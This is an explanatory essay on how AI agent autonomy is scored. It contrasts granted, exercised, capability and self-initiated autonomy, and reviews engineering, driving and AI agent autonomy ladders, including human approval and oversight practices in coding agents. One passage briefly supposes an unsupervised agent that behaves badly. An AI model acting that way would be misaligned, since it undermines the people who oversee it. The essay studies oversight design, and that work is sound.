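# Measuring AI autonomy and agentic capability on single scales

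## What is being scored when an AI system is called autonomous?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings, for example by searching the web, editing files, running code or sending messages. Most agents today combine a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a working loop. Developers, evaluators and governments often describe these systems with a single scale, which ranks them by giving each one a single level or number. Some single scales are ladders of about five levels. Another is the time horizon, the length of task that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task. A third is the capability index, a number estimated from a system's results on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring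 rules.

Researchers do not agree on what these scales rank. Even the word "agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) shows this by comparing the definitions used by two leading companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which stresses the absence of the user. Anthropic's definition focuses on whether a language model directs its own process and choice of tools, which it could do with a user present throughout. Lassiter and Bent treat autonomy as one of five dimensions of being an agent, along with interaction with an environment, learning, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. People also use the word "autonomy" for at least four different properties.

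### Four properties under one word

Granted autonomy is how much a system may do without a person's direction or approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as a design decision that developers can make independently of the agent's capability. A highly capable agent has little granted autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator has a great deal if it runs in the background all day unsupervised.

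Agentic capability is how difficult a task a system can complete by itself when told to. Most agent benchmarks are designed to measure this capability, and the time horizon metric expresses it in hours.

Self-initiation is the extent to which a system starts activity that nobody requested or scheduled. It differs from granted autonomy, though the two are easy to confuse. At the top of Feng and colleagues' ladder, the user can only watch or press an off-switch, but the agent's work still begins with a user's request. A borderline case is an agent that runs system checks on a "heartbeat", a recurring signal that wakes it up. Nobody requests each check, but somebody set up the signal, so the checks count as scheduled work.

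Exercised autonomy is how independently a system works when people use it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes it as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped by the model's behaviour, the user's oversight habits and the product's design. The same model can therefore exercise far more autonomy in one deployment than in another.

A coding agent might be able to finish a job that would take a programmer a full day, but have settings that make it ask for approval before every command, and never start work unasked. Its user has seen hundreds of harmless requests and now approves new ones without reading them. This agent has high agentic capability, low granted autonomy and no self-initiation, but its exercised autonomy is high because, in effect, it alone decides what happens. A ladder based on permissions would correctly place its granted autonomy near the bottom,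 and a time horizon would correctly place its capability near the top.

It is realistic to expect some users to approve an agent's actions carelessly. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask before running commands or changing files, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the resulting inattention "approval fatigue". *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. It also reports that in August 2026 the company stopped making approval of each command the default on most paid subscriptions. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the 97% approval rate alone does not prove inattention, but the much higher rejection rate for plans makes it more likely.

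Each property can change while the others stay the same. If the developer turns the prompts off, granted autonomy rises sharply but exercised autonomy hardly changes, because nobody was reading them. If the user starts reading the prompts, exercised autonomy falls, even with the same model and settings. A better model raises capability without changing any permissions. Self-initiation can also rise alone. At the lowest of Feng and colleagues' levels, the agent watches its user work and suggests search queries without being asked, but executes nothing until the user agrees.

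In records of real use, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anyone who wants a single figure for exercised autonomy has to decide how to weigh these two trends against each other.

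Anthropic also compared its longest turns, about 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile, with an estimate from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR had found that the model Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that people give models less latitude than the models can handle. That may be right, but the durations can't establish it, because METR's figure is the time a human would need and Anthropic's is the time the model ran. A fast model might do five hours of human work in 42 minutes. Better evidence comes from the trend between October 2025 and January 2026, when the longest turns nearly doubled in length without sharp jumps as new models came out. This suggests that users' habits and the product itself affected turn length, as well as model capability. Anthropic's data come from only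 one of its products, and overwhelmingly from software work.

### Why people want one number

There are decent reasons to use a single number even though four properties are involved. Researchers can plot systems from different years on one line and extend the line forward. A journalist or a minister can repeat "level 3" or "five hours" without a page of explanation. A rule that takes effect at a threshold also needs a quantity that can cross it. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, lists comparison, forecasting and licensing thresholds among the reasons AI needs sound measures at all.

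Such a number comes from turning different qualities into amounts of one common measure, which sociologists call commensuration. A house price does this with a roof, a garden and a commute, and a capability index does it with coding, web search and mathematics.

### What the numbers allow people to conclude

Two systems scored 4 and 2 may differ in rank, in amount, or only in name. The usual method for distinguishing these cases comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years, without reaching agreement, whether anyone can measure a sensation such as loudness. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that measurement means assigning numerals to things according to rules, and that different rules produce different types of scale. The type of scale is determined by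 which changes to the numbers would lose no information. A claim based on the numbers is about the things measured only if it holds under all of those changes, since otherwise it depends on an arbitrary choice of numerals.

Most of the examples below come from Perrier, who applied Stevens's four types of scale to AI. The interval example relies on item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and the difficulty of the items from the same results.

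| Scale type | Changes that lose nothing | AI example | A statement it permits | A statement it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Model architectures coded 1, 2, 3 | "These two systems share an architecture" | "Architecture 3 ranks above architecture 1" |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Leaderboard places, autonomy levels | "Level 4 is above level 2" | "Level 4 is twice level 2" |
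| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding any constant | A capability score from item response theory | "A leads B by as much as B leads C" | "A is twice as capable as B" |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Training time, energy use | "Training A took twice the energy of training B" | "A's energy figure is 500", with no unit |

The ordinal row matters most for autonomy ladders. Suppose someone renumbers a ladder's levels from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to 1, 3, 4, 5 and 10. The order and definitions stay the same, but the old levels 2 and 4 are now 3 and 5, so one number is no longer twice the other. The ranking of averages can also reverse. Suppose one firm runs agents at levels 1 and 5, and a second runs agents at levels 3 and 4. The second firm has the higher average on the old numbering, 3.5 against 3, but the first has the higher average on the new one, 5.5 against 4.5,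 even though the agents are the same.

Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales. Equal differences in temperature stay equal when converted from one to the other, but ratios change. For example, 20 degrees Celsius is twice 10 degrees Celsius, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees. Hours are a ratio scale, so four hours is double two hours in any unit of time. But concluding that a system with a four-hour time horizon is twice as capable as one with a two-hour horizon requires a separate argument.

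Statisticians have long objected to using these types as a list of forbidden calculations. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) argue that such bans do not work in practice, because analysts who ignore them often get useful results. They retell a parable by Frederic Lord, in which freshmen suspect that a professor has sold them unusually low football jersey numbers. Jersey numbers are pure labels, yet averaging them is a sensible way to test the suspicion. Stevens himself conceded part of this, writing that "illegal" averages of ordinal data often lead to fruitful results. In its usage study, Anthropic similarly has a model rate the autonomy of individual agent actions from 1 to 10 and averages the ratings over groups of similar actions. It warns that the scores serve for comparing actions with each other and mean less in absolute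 terms. That seems a fair use. But the objection does not justify saying "level 4 is twice level 2", because nobody has carried out a procedure that compares the two amounts.

Velleman and Wilkinson also point out that percentages fit none of the four scale types well, because they are bounded at 0 and 100. Many benchmark scores are percentages. A rise from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of a system's failures, while a rise from 89% to 99%, also ten points, removes ten elevenths of them.

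Perrier raises an earlier question, whether a scale of capability exists to be classified. The paper sets out a programme for a measurement theory of AI that would draw on the representational theory of measurement, which covers when numbers can stand for relations between things; the mathematics of probability and measure; and the practical sciences of physical and psychological testing. The approach would differ by layer. Engineers can already measure a data centre's power use with calibrated instruments, but a trait such as capability has to be inferred from behaviour, much as psychologists infer a personality trait.

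On the representational view, a scale of capability begins with the relation "is at least as capable as". One number per system can represent this relation only if the relation connects every pair of systems and is transitive, meaning that if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A is at least as capable as C. AI systems can break both conditions. Suppose three systems finish in the order A, B, C on coding, B, C, A on web research, and C, A, B on data analysis. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two tasks out of three. A developer can still give each task a weight and publish a total, but the winner then depends on the weights. Perrier accepts that a single linear scale for capability might not exist, and that partial or multi-dimensional orderings might be needed instead. The paper is an outline that leaves the formal development to other work, and it does not test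 whether present systems meet the conditions.

### From a score to a property, and from a property to a decision

A well-constructed scale can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the property its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychological testing, where traits such as extraversion can't be observed directly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) break a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim based on the result. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly.

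This can go wrong in two standard ways, both named in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). Construct underrepresentation means the test covers only part of the property. A benchmark of tidy, well-described bug fixes would have this problem if used to score the coding agent, whose day's job also includes working out what the client wants. Construct-irrelevant variance means something other than the property affects the score, as when an agent solves the problem but fails for putting the answer in the wrong format. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks demand specific output formats.

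A review of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences found that about 78% defined the phenomenon they tested, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions contested. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The reviewers give "agentic capabilities" as an example of a composite, an ability made up of several others, such as recognising what a user intends and producing structured output. They recommend measuring each part of a composite separately. The percentages are approximate because two reviewers coding the same article agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review includes no articles from after 2024.

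*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) attributes the problem to a missing stage. Social scientists move from a background concept, with all its loose meanings, to a systematised concept with an explicit definition, then to an instrument and finally to measurements. People who evaluate AI tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument, so with autonomy they skip the stage of stating which of the four properties the test is meant to measure.

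Basing a decision on a score takes a second step, even when the score is valid. Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, holds that validating a score means judging how plausible the claims based on it are, and asks test-makers to write out the inferences and assumptions that connect the score to those claims. Suppose the coding agent passes 80% of a benchmark's tasks. The first step is to infer the agent's capability from that result, in this case that it can usually finish a day's programming. The second is to infer from that capability what a decision-maker needs to know. A company considering whether to let the agent work on live customer systems needs to know what it does in the other 20% of cases, whether anyone would notice in time, and how much damage its mistakes would do. The company can't infer any of this from the agent's capability. *Measurement Without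 Validity* (2026) uses the term "predictive criterion validity" for one part of the link between score and decision, whether the score predicts performance in real deployment.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a brief for policymakers, warns against generalising from mathematical olympiad questions to abilities that also need common sense and adaptability. It suggests asking exactly what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two.

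An accurate test result can still mislead about risk. Feng and colleagues imagine a safety framework that tests whether an agent can earn money entirely by itself. One agent passes, and another fails only because it stops for an approval that any user could give with a click. The results are accurate, but the two agents carry similar risks.

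## Why did engineers come to doubt single levels of machine autonomy?

Engineers were ranking machines by autonomy decades before language models existed. The best-known scale comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who worked at MIT on undersea vehicles that a person controls from the surface. Computers had become small and cheap enough to take over part of the operator's job, and *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) distinguished ten ways to divide the work between operator and computer.

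| Level | Division of the work | What changes at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything | |
| 2 | The computer offers options | Who finds the options |
| 3 | The computer also recommends one | Who recommends |
| 4 | The computer picks an action, and the person decides whether to carry it out | Who selects |
| 5 | The computer acts if the person approves | Who acts |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the person stops it in time | Approval becomes a veto |
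| 7 | The computer does the whole job and must report it | The veto goes |
| 8 | It reports only if the person asks | Reporting on request |
| 9 | It reports only if it decides to | Reporting at its discretion |
| 10 | It also decides whether to do the job at all | Whether to act |

The ladder's levels first concern who chooses an action, then whether the computer needs permission, then what it reports, and finally who decides whether to act at all. The ladder mostly ranks granted autonomy, with something close to self-initiation at the top, and leaves out how hard the job is and how well the computer does it. Some machines have no clear place on it. For example, an undersea arm might need approval before it unscrews a nut, but afterwards report what it did only if the operator asks. Its permissions would put it at level 5 and its reporting at level 8.

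Sheridan and Verplank probably did not intend their levels as a measuring instrument. In other work from the same period, they said the computer could extend the operator's abilities or relieve, back up or replace the operator, and they did not rank these roles. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected, and they continued to do so. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, includes a table of automation levels "from high to low".

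### Splitting the ladder by function

In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens divided automation into four functions, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. An airliner's collision-avoidance system, for example, tracks nearby aircraft, works out the threat and tells the pilots to climb or descend. On most aircraft the pilots then fly the manoeuvre. The system is therefore highly automated in the first two functions, fairly highly in the third and hardly at all in the fourth. An average of the four levels would not show that the pilots still have to move the controls, which is the fact that matters most to them.

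The four scales kept one assumption of the original ladder, that more work for the computer means less control for the person. Anti-lock brakes are a counterexample. They take over the job of pumping the brakes rapidly, which lets the driver steer during an emergency stop.

Some researchers also doubt that such models predict what operators do. In a reply to their colleague David Kaber, the human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of types and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want researchers to study the problems that designers of real workplaces face instead of constrained, artificial situations.

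### Scoring the mission and the surroundings

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to add what Sheridan and Verplank had left out. From 2003 it held 17 workshops with government laboratories, the armed services and contractors, who wanted one way to measure autonomy in any unmanned system, from aircraft to search-and-rescue robots. In *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) illustrate the problem with the example of a washing machine, which needs nobody during a wash cycle but which few people would rate as highly autonomous. The group therefore scored systems on three axes: mission complexity, environmental complexity and independence from people.

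The first two axes resemble agentic capability, but the third is harder to classify. The group defined it as the independence that people can allow a system, which is granted autonomy. Its reference scale, however, uses the share of time a person spends interacting with the system, which is 66% to 95% at level 1, 6% to 35% at level 7, and approaches zero at level 10. This is closer to exercised autonomy, so an operator who stopped paying attention would raise the score.

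Combining the scores proved difficult even within one axis. In an illustration, one step of a reconnaissance mission scores 6 on a metric with a weight of 1 and 8 on a metric with a weight of 1.2. Huang and colleagues multiply each score by its weight, add the results and divide by the number of metrics:

(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8

A standard weighted average divides by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and gives 7.1. The group had not settled whether the weights should add up to a fixed total. It also thought the lowest score was sometimes the right one to use, because a vehicle that perceives its surroundings poorly cannot carry out complex tactics. The step would score 6 under that rule, although the vehicle's behaviour is the same in all three calculations.

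The axes also overlap. For example, a rubble pile is part of a search mission's environment and also much of what makes the mission complex. The group could not agree on whether a mission's complexity depends on how much people take part. It also could not decide whether a large ground vehicle should score higher than a small one because it can cross wide ditches, or lower because it cannot use narrow bridges.

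The group considered averaging the three axes into a single index, but its members generally thought this would oversimplify. It renamed its central concept from "levels of autonomy" to "contextual autonomous capability", and kept "autonomy level" only for independence from people. The members had spent four years trying to build a common scale, so their doubts carry more weight than an outsider's would. But they regarded the framework as unfinished, and better metrics might have solved some of the problems.

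### The Pentagon's advisers reject levels

The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the Department of Defense abandon levels of autonomy. Its task force thought that the armed forces made too little use of proven functions such as automatic landing, partly because talk of levels encouraged commanders to imagine machines beyond anyone's control.

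The Defense Science Board's main argument was that a system has no single level of autonomy. An unmanned aircraft can follow its route by itself while a person operates its camera, so it is at two levels at once. The division of work also changes between take-off, the main mission and landing. According to the Board, Sheridan's levels were terms for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment, and the military services had misread them as steps of increasing difficulty for a whole vehicle.

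The Board believed that this misreading led programme managers to turn the levels into development targets. Developers built the computer functions required for the next level instead of looking for the best combination of human and machine abilities. The resulting designs worked in expected conditions but needed extra staff when something unexpected happened.

Looking at one aircraft is enough to check the claim that a system can be at several levels at once, but the claim that levels led to brittle designs rests on the task force's review of Pentagon-funded studies and on what it saw in the services' programmes. The task force offers no comparison of projects with and without levels, and rushed wartime deployment, which it also criticised, could explain some of the same failures.

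The Board proposed replacing levels with three questions for designers to consider: which decisions the computer takes over from the vehicle operator, the team leader and the mission commander; how this changes during the mission; and what the system gives up in return. A planner that finds the best route in familiar conditions, for instance, may cope badly with surprises. Three years later, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing by the head of the Pentagon's autonomy research group, repeated this framework.

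*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) gave a more general reason for the Board's findings. In everyday speech, "autonomous" can mean self-sufficient, as when a person can live independently, or self-directed, as when a region governs itself. For machines, self-sufficiency is close to agentic capability, and self-directedness is close to granted autonomy. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than the agency allowed. Because a mistake would have had such serious consequences, a large team of engineers managed them closely from Earth. The opposite error is to give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify.

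Bradshaw and colleagues conclude from this that levels of autonomy are not consistently ordinal. A machine can be low on self-sufficiency and high on self-directedness, and the idea of autonomy does not determine whether it ranks above or below a rover with the reverse combination.

A single level is least informative about machines in which the two properties are out of balance, such as an incompetent machine that nobody supervises. Those are the machines a safety engineer most needs to find. A defender of levels could reply that the two properties usually rise together. Bradshaw and colleagues want designers to keep them in balance, and if every designer succeeded, one number would describe both quite well.

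### What the driving levels classify

Numbered levels nevertheless became the standard way to talk about self-driving cars. SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued its levels in 2014. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a later edition written jointly with the International Organization for Standardization, defines six levels by who performs each part of the moment-to-moment driving, and where.

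| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when something fails | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system (one of the two) | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | A person who must be ready | Limited conditions |
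| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a human could drive |

The levels apply to a feature while it is switched on, so one car can have a Level 2 feature for city streets and a Level 3 feature for traffic jams. The levels describe the roles that the designer intended. According to SAE International, a driver who ignores the road while using Level 1 cruise control still has the role of driver. The levels therefore classify granted autonomy but not exercised autonomy. They also leave out self-initiation, even at Level 5, because the definition of the driving task excludes choosing a destination and when to travel.

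The levels also don't measure how well a system drives. A Level 4 shuttle might follow one fixed route around a company campus, while a Level 2 feature handles thousands of kilometres of motorway with a person watching. PAVE's *Simplified Proposal for Vehicle Automation Modes* warns that higher levels have more control authority but are not necessarily safer. The manufacturer assigns the level, and an outside tester could not determine it by driving the car. SAE International notes that nobody can derive the necessary information empirically, because it concerns what the designer expects of the user.

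In the 2018 edition of its taxonomy, SAE called the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that they imply no order of merit, technical sophistication or deployment. SAE was right about merit, but the levels do form an ordinal scale of how much of the driving task the designer has handed over, because at each level the system does everything it did at the level below and something more. People understandably read this scale as a ranking of the cars.

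### The case against the driving levels

Sociologists who study self-driving cars argue that numbering the levels from 0 to 5 makes more autonomy look like progress and Level 5 look like the natural goal, and that this affects what companies build and how governments plan. They say engineers then focus on sensors and computing power and give less attention to road design, digital maps and communication between vehicles. Automated railways developed differently. London's Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers on board since 1987, using fairly simple automation on a closed track. SAE's summary table covers the surroundings that make such a system possible with only one word, "Limited". People describe both the converted minivans that Waymo tested on public roads in Arizona and the slow shuttles at Heathrow Airport as Level 4, though they have little in common.

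The order of the levels is also a poor guide to difficulty. Level 3 may be harder to engineer safely than Level 4, because it depends on a person who has stopped watching the road and must take over at short notice. Companies also often describe test cars as Level 4 when a safety driver is ready to intervene. If the car needs that driver to operate safely, it is at most Level 3 and has all the problems of handing over control.

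These criticisms are most convincing about how people misuse the levels, but it is harder to know how much difference the levels themselves made. Car companies had commercial reasons to promise full autonomy, and investors would probably have rewarded those promises under any naming scheme. SAE has tried to correct the misuse by adding explanations, but most people who hear "Level 4" will read none of them. In the post *SAE Levels of Driving Automation*, committee member Smith described the original document as a 12-page report, and the 2021 edition has 41 pages.

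### Why the driving levels survived

SAE's levels serve one purpose well, stating what a person in the car has to do. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, gives the rule for the lower levels: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". An engineer can design warnings around that expectation, and a legislator can write a rule that applies only to features without a driver. After a crash, a court can start from what the manufacturer expected of the user. SAE International lists clarifying the driver's role and settling the scope of laws among its purposes.

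However, a system's level does not determine who is at fault in a crash, and SAE International describes the roles it defines as technical rather than legal. If a manufacturer knows that people stop watching a Level 2 system that rarely makes mistakes, a crash caused by inattention is foreseeable, and a court might hold the manufacturer partly liable even though the driver's duty was clear. Assigning people a duty is of limited use if they predictably fail to carry it out.

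The levels probably survived because SAE attempted less than NIST did. They cover one familiar task, whose parts engineers could list and hand over to the machine in a sensible order. They rank only the intended division of roles, so nobody has to weigh a difficult environment against a complex mission. Manufacturers can also assign a level without measuring anything, which makes the scheme easy to use but gives outsiders little to check. Even some critics want engineers to keep using it. Koopman (2021), a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed separate categories based on the driver's responsibilities, to complement engineers' use of SAE's levels.

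Researchers have since cited the driving levels as a model for AI agents. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) do so in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, and they expect autonomy levels to help organisations allocate accountability between users and developers. But a general-purpose agent might book a flight and then rewrite a database, and no standard list of subtasks covers both.

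## How are AI agents assigned levels of autonomy?

Schemes published between 2023 and 2026 assign AI agents levels of autonomy based on the user's role, the AI's role, the agent's source code or its observed behaviour. They rely on these because AI agents have no standard list of subtasks to classify.

The schemes are easier to compare on one example. A programmer asks a coding agent for a new feature. The agent works for hours in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, then proposes its changes to the project. It cannot merge them into the main version of the code until somebody approves them. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* describes a product that works much like this on GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code.

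### Levels that describe the user's role

To show that autonomy is a design choice, Feng and colleagues keep the model, tools, computer and request the same, and vary only what the user does. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | What happens in their example |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans the research, and the agent summarises reports or completes code on demand |
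| L2 | Collaborator | Both work from a shared plan and divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice, and the user can request changes but may be unable to take over |
| L4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, lacks a password or needs permission for a consequential action |
| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off |

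A customer can sometimes change how much autonomy an agent is granted without changing the model. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a new setting that lets project administrators remove a human approval step. By default, a person must approve automated workflows, such as tests, before they run on the agent's code, because those workflows may have access to secrets.

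The coding agent in the example fits L4 best, because it plans and works alone and needs a sign-off for one consequential action. But a reviewer who sends the code back with comments is acting as an L3 consultant, and the user is closer to an L5 observer during the hours the agent spends in the sandbox. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts the levels for regulated settings such as public administration, and treats a fixed checkpoint as moving an agent toward L4 at that step only. Feng and colleagues draw a fine distinction between two coding agents, putting GitHub's Copilot agent at L3 and Devin at L4 based on releases and demonstrations up to June 2025.

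It is also unclear whose approval counts. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issued the original request, which may be another AI system. But in GitHub projects that require approvals, a reviewer other than the person who asked Copilot for the work must approve it, so the approver is not the user in Feng and colleagues' sense. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that a project can also let an AI reviewer's approvals count, although this is off by default. An L4 rating therefore doesn't guarantee that a person will review the work.

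*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) applied the levels to 30 prominent agents and found that most cover a range. It rated OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent L2 to L4, and Comet, a browser agent from Perplexity, L4 to L5. HubSpot's Breeze lets companies build their own agents. A person sets up a Breeze agent at L1 to L3, but the finished agent can run at L5 whenever a change in the company's data triggers it. The ratings are based on public information, not on tests of how the agents behave. Even so, they are good evidence against giving a whole product one level, because the ranges come from features that the companies themselves document. The Defense Science Board made the same argument about unmanned aircraft in 2012.

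### Certifying a maximum level

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The body would then run its own private tests. A certificate would cover one set of technical specifications and one environment, so the developer would have to renew it after a change such as giving the agent a tool that can alter a database. Certificates could also help developers decide which agents to combine, since in a team of only L1 agents, each would wait for instructions that none of the others gives.

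Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation", which assigns an agent's level by the least help it needs to reach a chosen success rate on a set of benchmark tasks. The agent first attempts the tasks alone, and if it reaches that rate, it counts as L5. If it falls short, a standby user gives approvals in the next round, as at L4, then advice, as at L3, and so on until the agent reaches the rate.

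This procedure does not quite measure what the levels define. If a developer installs a better model, the agent needs less help, so its measured level may rise even though its permissions are the same. A more worrying case is an unsupervised agent that often fails and has no means of involving its user. It is L5 by design, but it fails the first round and cannot pass the later ones because it has no way to accept help, so the procedure never assigns it a level. Feng and colleagues offer the procedure only as a sketch, and evaluators could probably fix it by inspecting an agent's permissions first and using the tests to check that the agent keeps to them.

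### Levels that describe the AI's role

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed an earlier scale in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They focused mainly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. They rate capability by how well a system performs and over how wide a range of tasks. They rate autonomy separately, on a scale whose levels are named after the AI's role. Two of the level names are easy to confuse because they appear in opposite order in the two papers.

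| Level | User's role (Feng and colleagues) | AI's role (Morris and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | No AI |
| 1 | Operator | Tool |
| 2 | Collaborator | Consultant |
| 3 | Consultant | Collaborator |
| 4 | Approver | Expert |
| 5 | Observer | Agent |

Morris and colleagues use "consultant" for an AI that does substantial work, such as summarising a set of documents, but only when a person calls on it, whereas Feng and colleagues use it for a person whom the agent asks for advice. An agent "at consultant level" may therefore be following a person's lead or taking the lead itself.

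Morris and colleagues argue that capability "unlocks" levels of autonomy but does not determine them. Designers can always choose a lower level than the AI could handle, just as a driving instructor might prefer a car with no automation for a beginner. For most levels, Morris's team judges which capabilities would make that level possible and which would make it likely to succeed. For example, an AI that works as an equal collaborator is possible with "Emerging AGI", which is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. It is likely to succeed with "Competent AGI", which does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most tasks. These pairings are predictions, and no experiment supports them.

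The two scales also differ at the top. Morris and colleagues assume that a Level 5 AI behaves as people intend without continuous oversight and consults them when it should, whereas Feng and colleagues' L5 agent cannot consult its user. An agent that works alone for a week and asks one well-judged question could be at Level 5 on Morris and colleagues' scale, but at most L4 on Feng and colleagues'. Morris and colleagues' Level 5 also depends partly on trustworthiness, so an agent that ran unsupervised and behaved badly would have no obvious place on their scale.

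The coding agent probably belongs at their Level 4, where the AI drives the interaction and a person gives guidance and feedback. But it also fits Level 2, where the AI does substantial work only when a person invokes it, and where one example is programming with a code-generating model. The levels overlap because Level 2 is defined by who starts the work and Level 4 by who leads it. This caused little trouble in 2023, when most code-generating models returned control to the programmer within seconds, but an agent that works for hours on one request meets both definitions.

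### Scoring the code without running it

Cihon and colleagues assess an agent by reading its source code. This costs less than running tests, and a dangerous agent can do no harm during the assessment. They tried the method on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for assembling agents from language models. They rated each of five attributes as showing a lower, middle or higher level of autonomy. Two concern the agent's impact: the actions it can take and the environment it acts in. The other three concern oversight: how the developer organised interactions between agents, when a person has to step in, and whether anyone can see what the system is doing.

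A single setting in the code often determines the level. For human involvement, that setting is `human_input_mode`. Raters scored autonomy as lower for ALWAYS, where the agent consults a person after every step, middle for TERMINATE, where a person is involved in deciding when to stop, and higher for NEVER. For the environment, they checked whether the agent's code runs in a Docker container, a sealed-off software environment, or directly on the user's machine.

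Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen. Eight received the higher autonomy level for actions and seven for human involvement. None received it for observability, because all of them kept at least some record of what they did. Overall agreement between the raters was 0.64 out of a possible 1, ranging from 0.67 for the organisation of agents to 0.30 for actions. The figure for actions may understate agreement, because this statistic tends to fall when nearly every case gets the same rating. But actions were also hard to rate from AutoGen's settings, which do not show everything an agent can do if developers add their own tools or a second framework.

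Cihon and colleagues do not combine the five attributes into one level. Doing so would require deciding whether an agent that asks for approval only after trying several tools has more autonomy than one that asks after every mouse click. They leave that question open, but think the answer may depend on what the approvals are for.

The coding agent would get the higher level for actions because it can run any code. It would get the middle level for environment if its sandbox is an ordinary Docker container, and the lower level if the developer also limits its internet access, memory and computing power. Human involvement is harder to score because the rule that somebody must approve a merge is usually in the settings of the site that hosts the project, outside the agent's code. An inspector who reads only the code might find `human_input_mode` set to NEVER and choose the higher level, while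 one who knows the project's rules would probably choose the middle level.

### Why the classifications disagree

Changing one feature of the coding agent at a time shows what each scheme responds to.

| Scheme | Agent as described | Same agent on live servers, with no sandbox | Same agent in the sandbox, with no approval for merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | L4 | L4 | L5, if the user has no other way to step in |
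| Morris and colleagues | Level 4, arguably 2 | Level 4, arguably 2 | Level 5, if the agent knows when to consult people |
| Cihon and colleagues: environment | Middle | Higher | Middle |
| Cihon and colleagues: human involvement | Middle, or higher from the code alone | Middle, or higher from the code alone | Higher |

Moving the agent to live servers makes its mistakes far more serious, but its level on both role-based ladders stays the same. Feng and colleagues intended this, since they treat the environment separately. The unchanged level becomes a problem when people use the ladder to judge risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels as part of a method for sorting companies' own agents into risk tiers, on the principle that higher levels need more rigorous controls.

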